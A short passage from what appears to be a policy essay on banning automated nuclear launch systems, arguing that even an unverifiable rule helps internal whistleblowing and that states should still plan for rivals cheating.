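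A written rule can also help without foreign inspectors, because it gives a state's own engineers, lawyers and auditors a reason to refuse a dangerous design or report it. This benefit is largest in countries with independent courts and legislatures and smallest in dictatorships. But a mistaken launch by a democracy would be just as deadly, so it is still worth preventing.

An unverifiable rule would do harm if governments relied on it too much. A state that believed its rivals had no automatic launchers might take more risks in a crisis, such as attacking a command bunker. It could avoid this mistake by planning for the possibility that a rival had cheated. Schwartz and Horowitz similarly recommend that NATO hold war games on responding to automated nuclear threats even if states agree on a ban.
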